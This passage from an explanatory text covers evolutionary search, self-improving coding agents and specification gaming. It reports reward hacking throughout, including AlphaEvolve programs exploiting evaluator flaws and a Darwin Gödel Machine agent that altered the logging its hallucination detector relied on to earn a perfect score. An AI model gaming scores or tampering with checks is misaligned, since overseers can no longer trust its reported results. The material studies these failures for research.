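Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a less artificial case in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and the goal's direction. The usual score was how close the robot came to the goal, in straight-line distance, by the end of its trial. In the harder of two mazes, this score rewarded robots for entering dead ends near the goal, although the route to the goal first led away from it.

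Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal. It rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of past ones. Suppose k is 3 and a dead end is already crowded. Another robot that stops there, 1 unit from each of its three nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 1. A robot that turns back into an empty corridor might be 20, 22 and 24 units from its nearest neighbours, for a novelty of 22. Selection by the distance score would keep the first robot and discard the second.

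In the harder maze, selecting for closeness to the goal solved the problem in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4 of 40 runs, so selecting for closeness worked no better than random selection. In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, and selecting for closeness needed about 56,000.

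The maze's walls made this possible because, once robots had filled the dead ends, almost the only new places left were farther along the route. Scoring robots by distance along the corridors would also have helped, since it would lead them straight to the goal. But the designer would need a map of the maze to write that score, and having the map would leave little to search for.

### Stepping stones

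An archive can also keep poor candidates as possible parents, which can save many evaluations. In the example of the string with a three-bit gap, the simple algorithm needed 2.65 million evaluations on average to get from 97 ones to 100, because it discarded every string with 98 or 99. If a MAP-Elites grid has one cell for each number of ones, a string with 98 ones gets its own cell, however low its score, and can become a parent.

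The search can then cross the gap one bit at a time. On average, it takes about 90 tries for a parent with 97 ones to produce a child with 98, about 135 more to get from 98 to 99, and about 270 more to reach 100, or roughly 495 in total. The program picks each parent from at most 100 occupied cells, so crossing the gap takes at most about 50,000 evaluations on average, about a fiftieth of the original wait.

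Whether the grid keeps the stepping stone depends on the feature used to sort the strings. A grid that sorted them by their first few bits would often put strings with 97 and 98 ones in the same cell, where the higher-scoring string would replace the stepping stone. Final position was a similarly good choice of feature for the maze, because every solution must end at the goal.

An objection to novelty search is that most new behaviour is useless, and a large space has endless room for it. Lehman and Stanley found this when they opened the hard maze so that robots could wander outside indefinitely. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and the distance score in 2 of 100, which isn't a significant difference. The space also grows very quickly as features are added. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 kinds of behaviour and twelve give a trillion.

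Quality-diversity search addresses this by bringing the score back, but only to compare candidates that behave similarly. Lehman and Stanley went on to combine novelty with competition between similar candidates, and MAP-Elites does something comparable within each cell of its grid. This works well when a few features capture the differences that matter. A grid over twelve features, each split into ten ranges, would need a trillion cells, so the designer still has to guess which differences could lead to better solutions.

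### Choosing parents by their descendants

Even with a good archive, the program still has to select the next parent. MAP-Elites picks one at random, which is practical when each trial takes little compute. Trials take a lot of compute for a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software, because a single task can take many calls to the model.

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code, and it treats an agent's coding skill as evidence of its skill at self-improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that repeated improvement in this system depends on better coders also being better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they are and introduces a system that chooses parents differently.

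Their measure is clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Under the usual rule for picking the final agent, the CMP of agent a is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], for a′ in the clade of a

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, the maximum is over the clade as it stands when the search ends, and E averages over the ways the search could go. CMP resembles potentiation in that it values a candidate by what may follow from it. But Wang and colleagues need no restarts, because they estimate CMP from tests that the search has already run:

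estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its three children pass 5, 5 and 4. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its children pass 6, 7 and 6. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its descendants) has passed 20 of 40 tasks, while B's has passed 23. The estimated success rates are therefore 0.50 and 0.575, so B is more likely to become the next parent. The choice is partly random, so agents with few test results are sometimes chosen. Agents are selected for testing separately, with more tests going to those that do well themselves, which moves the clade's average towards the scores of its best members.

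Iterated PBT uses a similar idea when it restarts. It judges a set of initial hyperparameters by the best score among all descendants of the networks that started with it.

Wang and colleagues tested how well an agent's own score predicted its descendants' success. In completed searches, they found the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself, and compared it with the predictions used by the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA (another self-improving coding agent) and their own system. The first two relied on the agent's own performance. The two sets of tasks were a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software problems, and tasks from Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages. The correlations below give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

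| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified sample | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance, as used by SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own performance, as used by the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own performance accounted for only about 8 to 20 percent of the variation in its best descendant's score. Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate, so that the score being predicted could not count toward the prediction.

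Part of the weak correlation may be noise. An agent that would pass half of all tasks can easily pass 3 or 7 out of 10, so its own score can look like a poor predictor even if its true ability is a good one. The clade estimate pools more tests, so it is less noisy. The trees were also small, since the new system's rule for adding agents allows only about 55 in a search of 800 tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead over SICA on the software sample shrinks to a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44, though its correlation on Polyglot rises to 0.87. The evidence supports choosing parents by their clade's results, but it doesn't establish how far coding skill and skill at self-improvement diverge.

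Starting from an agent that solved 40 percent of the 60 software tasks, SICA reached 50.0 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7. The last two differ by only two tasks. On Polyglot, the three systems rose from 20.3 percent to 25.4, 27.1 and 30.5. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a larger advantage in compute, using 517 CPU-hours on the software tasks while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Some of that reduction comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from how the program chooses parents.

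The new measure adds no information about an agent with no children, because the agent's clade contains only itself and the estimate is just its own score. A promising agent with bad early results therefore depends on the randomness in selection to get its first child.

Later systems have scored much higher on the same 60 tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a result of 78.3 percent from Liu and colleagues, but they used a different language model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better way of choosing parents.

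## What happens when the score differs from what the designer wanted?

A better way of choosing parents raises the score, but this helps the designer only to the extent that a higher score means a result closer to the goal. The robot that flung itself forward was an invented example of scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures have seen many real examples.

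### Tall creatures and empty lists

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, crawl or slither, and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to the collection of stories by Lehman and colleagues, the early runs produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. A falling tower moves fast, and some somersaulted as they landed, which kept them moving longer. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to topple before the measurement began.

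Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose from the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high. They had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air without a jump.

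GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. The goal is a correct program, and the score is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, which they kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files. Every candidate then received a perfect score, so selection had no basis for choosing among them.

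William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement by its energy, calculated with a model that the physicists had tested thoroughly. It placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

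Robert Feldt wanted a controller to brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier, and he scored controllers partly on low mechanical stress. He expected the search to take many generations, but almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once. The controllers were applying a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a software bug. It still counts as a specification error in the sense used for the robots, because Feldt would have rejected the braking if the simulator had shown him the real force.

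### The same thing in machine learning

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, adds 26 stories from machine learning more widely. Many come from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the score the reward and this kind of failure reward hacking. The table gives five.

| System | Goal | Score | What training produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in the game CoastRunners | Win the race | Points in the game | A boat that circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappear |
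| Army in StarCraft II | Destroy the enemy | Damage to enemy health and shields | Units that let enemy shields recover and then damage them again |
| Robot claw | Grasp an object | A person's choice between video clips | A claw that sits between the camera and the object |
| Player of Pokémon Red | Explore the game world | Screen images unlike any seen before | A player that stays near animated water and flowers |
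| Player of NetHack | Reach a character called the Oracle | A check for the Oracle's symbol beside the player | A player that eats a hallucinogenic mould until a nearby monster looks like the Oracle |

The CoastRunners boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20 percent more than human players on average. The Pokémon reward resembles novelty search, which did well in the maze. The Pokémon reward failed because the animations supplied endless new images, much as the open ground outside the maze supplied new places to stand.

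In the claw experiment, a person replaced the formula, which is the obvious remedy when a formula misses something that people can see. But the person watched from a single camera, and from there a claw in front of the object looked like a claw holding it. (Programs have also fooled language models in the role of judge.)

NetHack is the most worrying of the five cases for anyone who trusts a score, because nothing looked wrong until the researchers examined what the player had been doing. It reached the Oracle in 40 percent of games, on a task where earlier methods had often failed. No earlier algorithm had found the trick it used, and the researchers suspected that their method found it by exploring better and so reaching rarer parts of the game. If so, this is a real example of weak search hiding a specification error, as it did when the shuffling population never got near the fling.

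### Why stories give no rate

Lehman and colleagues found their 32 stories by asking on mailing lists. Of the 26 stories in the newer collection, 16 are new first-hand accounts and the rest come from interviews, papers and blog posts. Neither group counted the runs in which the score worked, so the 32 stories could come from a few hundred runs or from many millions. Both collections also omit loopholes that nobody noticed, so even the count of failures is too low by an unknown amount.

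The stories show that these failures happen to experienced researchers using scores that looked reasonable. Lehman and colleagues also say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. This is an informed opinion about the kinds of surprises, not an estimate of how often runs go wrong. They suggest a survey of researchers as future work.

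Measuring a rate requires choosing a set of runs in advance and applying the same check to all of them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several such measurements for language models. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recorded cheating in 80 percent of attempts with one prompt, and in 95 percent when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. Transluce, another testing group, examined transcripts of ordinary coding sessions and judged that nearly 2 percent contained severe cheating. The two groups used different tasks and definitions, so neither group's results give a general rate. Studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two that found they mostly do and one that found they cheat less.

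### Four forms of Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four forms in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the four forms to language models, and the same forms fit the robots.

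- **Regressional.** The score is the goal plus some error. The top scorer is likely to be good, and also likely to have had a favourable error, so it disappoints.
- **Extremal.** The score follows the goal among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. Distance covered is a decent measure of walking until the population includes a robot that flings itself.
- **Causal.** Something that goes along with the goal doesn't bring it about. If one number drives both the hips and the tail, robots that wag more also walk better. Scoring the wag then works until a mutation gives the tail its own control, after which selection can produce wagging without walking.
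- **Adversarial.** The system under test acts to manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this in 2022. Selection can produce something that looks much the same without any planning, as when digital organisms came to stop copying themselves in a test chamber.

The forms overlap, and a single case can be hard to assign to one of them. The distinction matters because more selection affects each form differently. Regressional error alone makes selection less effective, whereas extremal error can make it harmful.

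### The best of a hundred

Suppose a candidate's value to the designer is X and its score is X + Z, where Z is an independent error. Let X and Z both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

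The goal value of a candidate with score s is, on average,

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Both means are 0 and both variances are 1, so the expected goal value is half the score. The winner's expected goal value is therefore about 1.8, and the other half of its score is luck. The fraction at the end of the formula corresponds to heritability in the breeder's equation.

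The winner's score of 3.5 overstates its quality, but selection has still helped, since a random candidate averages 0 on the goal. Selecting from a larger pool helps more. The best of 1,000 candidates averages 4.6 on the score and 2.3 on the goal. With this kind of error, the expected goal value never falls as the score rises, so the only reason to stop early is to save compute.

That conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues derive the formula for errors that are either normal or confined to a very narrow range. Suppose the errors come from a Cauchy distribution instead. Its middle looks like a bell curve, but it has heavy tails, so very large values are not especially rare. About 3 percent of standard Cauchy errors exceed 10, while standard normal errors almost never do.

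| Candidates | Average best score, normal errors | Winner's goal value, normal errors | Winner's goal value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates still helps. With 100 candidates, the largest error is typically around 46, while goal values rarely go beyond 3 in either direction. The candidate with that error wins almost regardless of its goal value, so the choice is nearly random with respect to the goal, and with 1,000 candidates it is even closer to random. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case, but any error whose large values become rarer only as a power of their size eventually has the same effect. With milder tails, it takes more candidates before the winner's goal value starts to fall.

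A loophole has the same effect as one of these huge errors. In the Atari game Q\*bert, a run of evolution strategies found a bug that raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. No difference in skill at playing the game as intended could outweigh a gain that large. So before adding more candidates, it seems more useful for a designer to estimate the largest possible error than the average one.

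The table also understates the problem because its errors are independent of the goal, so a candidate with a huge error is only as bad as a random one. Exploiting a real loophole can make a candidate worse than a random one. The towers that scored well on speed had no legs, and the fling leaves the robot on its back.

### One round of selection on a learned score

Best-of-n sampling is a single round of selection with no offspring. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the answer with the highest score. The reward model learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer, but its scores contain errors, so the answer it scores highest may not be the one people would prefer.

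Measuring this with real people is expensive because it takes a great many judgements. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters in each proxy. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

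They needed a scale for the amount of selection, and used the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from the original ones as a group. For best-of-n it has an exact formula. Rank all the answers the model could give by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any u from 0 to 1. The best of n has the density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the very top answers become n times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of this ratio:

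KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 3.6, for 1,000 it is 5.9 and for 60,000 it is 10.0. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 2.3. Gao and colleagues work with the square root, d = √KL, and found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain over an unselected answer. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain fades. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

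With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 candidates raises the true score by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which means a KL of 4 and about 147 candidates. It falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The proxy score used for selection keeps rising throughout, so nobody could find the peak from that score alone.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. It then matched a test with n up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the original data. They attribute the shortfall in the initial rise mostly to regressional error and the later fall mostly to extremal error, which arises when strong selection picks answers unlike any the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

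Selection improved the answers of a 6-billion-parameter model less than those of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

Breeding programs usually run for many rounds, while best-of-n runs for only one. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding, since each step starts from where the last one stopped. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve, R = d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning also used far more KL for the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL for one method is little help in choosing one for another.

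### Later tests of the curve

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old, so the curve may not hold for newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, published in 2024, tested methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

That 2024 paper used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted GPT-4's judgements well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic. The paper also corrected for length during training to counter a known preference for long answers, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse.

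Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models and asked how much the number of comparisons matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached during selection.

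Their theory treats answers as draws from a bell curve, as in the best-of-100 example. If σ is the standard deviation of the goal value, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then no selection method can gain more than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first part, σ√(2K), is a limit even for a perfect score. It fits the early part of the 2022 curve, where the gain rises in proportion to d. The second part limits what can be learned from the comparisons. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37 percent.

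The measured peaks agreed with slow growth of this kind. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so that experiment doesn't distinguish between the two curves. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better when the labels had no noise. A designer can select harder with more data, but 500 times the data gives much less than 500 times the improvement.

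Both experiments use a gold model in place of people's judgements, so they leave out an important source of error. People's judgements can also differ from what they want, as happened with the claw. The real curve may therefore turn down earlier than it did in these experiments. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### When is a score safe to maximise?

One answer is to require an unhackable score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected value of the goal.

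This requirement rules out almost every score. Suppose a robot can stand, walk or run, and these are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the designer, but the score gives them 0, 0 and 1. One robot always walks. Another picks its behaviour at random, running 40 percent of the time and standing for the rest. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the expected score from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.8. The score is therefore hackable, even though it never ranks two of the three behaviours in the wrong order.

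Raising the score for walking to 0.4 doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that runs 45 percent of the time scores 0.45 but is worth only 0.9 to the designer, while walking is worth 1. Only a score of exactly 0.5 for walking removes every such mismatch, and the scores are then just half the designer's own values. Aouad and colleagues summarise the general result, which is that a nontrivial proxy that can't be hacked must rank all policies exactly as the goal does. A designer who could write such a score wouldn't need a proxy. A trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score, is also unhackable, but selection can't use it.

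The definition is demanding because it covers every possible policy, including ones that no search would produce. A designer only needs the candidates that selection picks to be better than the ones they replace. The score with normal errors meets that weaker standard even though it is hackable. It puts a quarter of all pairs of candidates in the wrong order, but the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is still much better than a random one.

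When the score matches the designer's goal, the strongest possible search is welcome. A Go program, for example, is rewarded for winning, which is what its designers want. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. Dharna and colleagues compare this move with the circling boat because the same kind of training produced both. Such training ignores how people usually do things, which is useful when the score covers everything the designer wants and harmful otherwise.

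Skalse and colleagues' result is a good reason not to trust a proxy without limit, but it doesn't show that moderate selection on one is harmful. The gold-model experiments suggest that such selection usually helps at first.

### Stopping early and scoring again

If the goal value rises and then falls, the designer can stop near the top. On the 2022 curve with the invented constants, choosing the best of 10 or the best of 1,000 gives more than 80 percent of the maximum gain, so a rough guess at the peak is good enough. A common alternative is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on the details of training.

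Early stopping has two weaknesses. The designer needs some way to judge progress toward the goal apart from the score, because the score doesn't peak when it is time to stop. Early stopping also helps only if selection finds real improvements before it finds exploits. Feldt's controllers exploited the overflow almost immediately, so a designer who stopped after a few generations would still have kept the bad solution.

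The other common response is held-out scoring, which tests the winner again in a way that played no part in selecting it. In the best-of-100 example, a second test with an independent error would give the winner about 1.8 on average, its true value, instead of 3.5. This is why Jaderberg and colleagues used a different classifier to report the quality of their generated images, and why Ferguson and Lalejini required a solution to pass 1,000 extra cases.

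Extra tests can also improve the selection itself. If each of the 100 candidates takes two independent tests and selection uses the average, the winner's expected goal value rises from 1.8 to 2.05. Spending the same 200 tests on 200 candidates, one each, gives only 1.94. With heavy-tailed errors the advantage of testing again can be far greater, as long as a lucky candidate doesn't get the same huge error twice. (With Cauchy errors it would be better to take the lower of the two scores than the average, since one enormous value dominates an average.)

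But a held-out score is reliable only while nobody selects on it. If a designer tries fifty versions of a system and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that version probably won partly by luck. The designer then needs a third test to find out how good the system is.

The designer could also change the score during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, stopping k times to collect new judgements and train a new reward model would add βd log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning. This would offset some of the later decline but would not reduce the part of the error that lowers α, such as ordinary noise. They did not test the estimate, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large k.

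All of these checks depend on the second score being wrong in different cases from the first. The empty list would also have passed a thousand more sorting tests of the same kind, but it would have failed a single test that counted the numbers in the output. More people watching the claw through the same camera would probably have been fooled too. The researchers solved that problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

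## What changes when a language model writes the variations?

Random mutation can find a flaw in a score only by chance. A language model that edits a program works from the task description, the parent program and sometimes the scoring code, so it can write changes meant to raise the score. This helps it find loopholes as well as good programs.

### Larger steps in familiar directions

On the string with a three-bit gap, random flips needed 2.65 million evaluations on average. A language model can change any number of lines at once, and the changes usually serve a purpose. If one proposal in a thousand made the right three-part change, finding it would take a thousand evaluations on average.

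The size of this benefit is unclear. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls language models "intelligent mutation operators" but includes no runs with random edits for comparison. The nearest measurement compares better-informed edits with less-informed ones. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe Vesper, a system whose coding agents run a program, read the errors and fix them before submitting it. They compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve in which a model writes each edit in a single reply. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible.

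OpenEvolve and Vesper both used GPT-5.2-Codex, with a budget of 40 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). OpenEvolve produced 1,510 programs, with a best score of 2.541, while Vesper produced 452, with a best score of 2.636. Vesper's fewer, better-tested edits did better here, but each score is the best of two runs, the systems differ in several ways, and Vesper's tokens cost more.

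A model also tends to make certain kinds of edits, which biases the variants much as folding biases RNA shapes. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on improving the same simple harness, the program that supplies a language model with its prompts, tools and control loop. Each model revised one harness repeatedly rather than breeding a population. All nine gained most on search tasks, by 12.5 to 34.8 points, while scores on office tasks changed by −0.6 to +3.3 points. The starting harness had only a command line, so adding web tools was also the easiest way to raise scores.

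The model's habits show more clearly in its later edits. Huang and colleagues traced three of the weaker runs. In each, the model quickly added the obvious tools and then kept adjusting prompts, filters and thresholds instead of redesigning anything. One run spent its last seven evaluations on such adjustments and gained nothing. From the scores alone, this looks the same as a local optimum, but a better harness may have been a single edit away, of a kind the model rarely proposed.

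### Results on problems with exact checks

AlphaEvolve's best-known results come from problems where a program can check the answer exactly. For example, anyone can confirm that a method for multiplying matrices works by expanding the algebra. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. On the 26 circles, Ishibashi and colleagues report a score of 2.6358 for AlphaEvolve and 2.6340 for the best human result.

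*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved on it in several. The paper also describes searches that exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some took advantage of the evaluator testing a constraint only at sample points when it should have held everywhere. Others exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluator.

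An evaluator that checks only sampled points can miss violations between them. Suppose a function must never fall below zero between x = 0 and x = 1, and the evaluator checks 11 evenly spaced points. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all 11 points and drops to −1 halfway between each pair. A grid of 1,001 points would catch this function but miss −sin²(1000πx). A reliable evaluator has to cover the whole interval, for example by calculating guaranteed bounds on the function between the points.

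Rounding tolerances cause similar trouble. If the circle evaluator ignored overlaps of up to 0.0002, every radius in a packing could grow by 0.0001, which would add 0.0026 to the sum of the radii. That is more than AlphaEvolve's lead over the best human result, so the validity of such a record depends on the evaluator's tolerance.

### What AlphaEvolve's users met

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is an interview study by AlphaEvolve's developers. They gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments. Before each launch, users could run a short test, and a language model given a list of known loophole patterns critiqued the setup. AlphaEvolve couldn't modify the evaluation function.

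Reward hacking remained common. In one experiment, the evolved program redefined a basic property of the data being measured, so the evaluator ran as written but returned a false score. Another user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study describes the critic as effective at spotting common hacks, but it reports no rates and had no comparison group without the critic, so the number of hacks the critic prevented is unknown. The critic also examined only the setup, before the search had written any programs that could exploit it.

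The programs often ran to more than a thousand lines, so users caught many problems by looking at what a program had built, such as a picture of the arrangement. They then changed the score and started again. One user's score rarely improved because it counted only complete solutions. The user asked about partial credit for nearly complete ones, and the developers suggested a high penalty for whatever was missing.

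Giving invalid solutions partial credit lets the search make gradual progress, but a program that breaks a rule can then outscore every valid one despite the penalty. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, warns about this. Suppose the best valid solution scores 100, and an invalid one scores 160 before a penalty of 50 for its one violation. The invalid solution still wins by 110 to 100. The penalty has to exceed 60 to prevent this, and the designer may not know that until a search has found the violation.

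Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of −10,000 or lower for reward hacks, but also partial credit for programs that nearly satisfy a constraint. These recommendations conflict unless the designer knows in advance which violations are near misses and which are hacks. One of the mathematicians sensibly avoided this problem by asking separately for the best score with no violations. The search can then build on invalid programs without returning one as the answer.

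### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the candidates are coding agents that write the variations themselves. The first agent had two tools, a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A language model proposes a new feature based on the parent's benchmark logs, and the parent adds the feature to its own code. The program then tests the new agent on coding tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code.

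Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked as parents, and those that already have many children are less likely, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine later replaced this rule with one based on an agent's descendants. Only the agents' prompts, tools and working methods evolve, while the underlying language models and the program that manages the archive stay fixed.

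After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. Useful changes included editing part of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed:

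| Version | Who writes the edits | Which agent is the parent | SWE-bench, percent | Polyglot, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | Any in the archive | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No self-modification | The starting agent | Any in the archive | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Greedy | The parent | The highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | The parent | The latest that still works | 23.0 | 14.0 |

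The last row overstates the archive's benefit because the search there always builds on its latest version, even after a bad edit. The greedy version is a fairer control. Keeping other parents available raised scores by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot compared with the greedy version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a greedy search would not have chosen them.

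Self-modification improved scores by about as much. It may have helped partly because fewer edits broke an agent's ability to edit code. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents kept that ability, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent wrote all the edits. The differences in score are uncertain, because 10 points on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system, which averaged 40.7 percent over three runs.

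The best Polyglot agent solved 30.7 percent of the full benchmark when it was tested again. The starting agent did equally well on the 50 tasks and the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been easier, and luck in selection probably explains much of the drop from 38.0 percent. The improvement was still real, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2 percent, although no Polyglot tasks were used to select it.

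### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues then used the same system for a different goal, finding agents that prevented hallucinated tool use. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything.

The score ran from 0 to 2. An agent earned up to 1 point for avoiding imaginary tool calls. If there were none, it could earn the rest if the model used real tools throughout. To detect imaginary calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever a tool ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents couldn't see the code for this check.

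After only two modifications, one agent scored a perfect 2.0, although the model could still invent tool calls. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, the agent had changed the logging that the detector relied on, so the detector found no invented calls. Another agent removed imaginary results from the model's text, which reduced the problem, and scored 1.67. A rule that kept only the top scorer would have discarded this second agent.

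Hiding the checking code didn't prevent this hacking, because the check depended on records that the agent's own code produced. An evaluator is therefore secure only if the agent can't tamper with anything it reads. Hiding the code still seems to have helped, since Zhang and colleagues say that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the code, though they give no rates.

The agent may not have intended to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which is a common kind of tidying. The selection rule rewards the edit equally whatever the agent intended.

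### How one false score takes over

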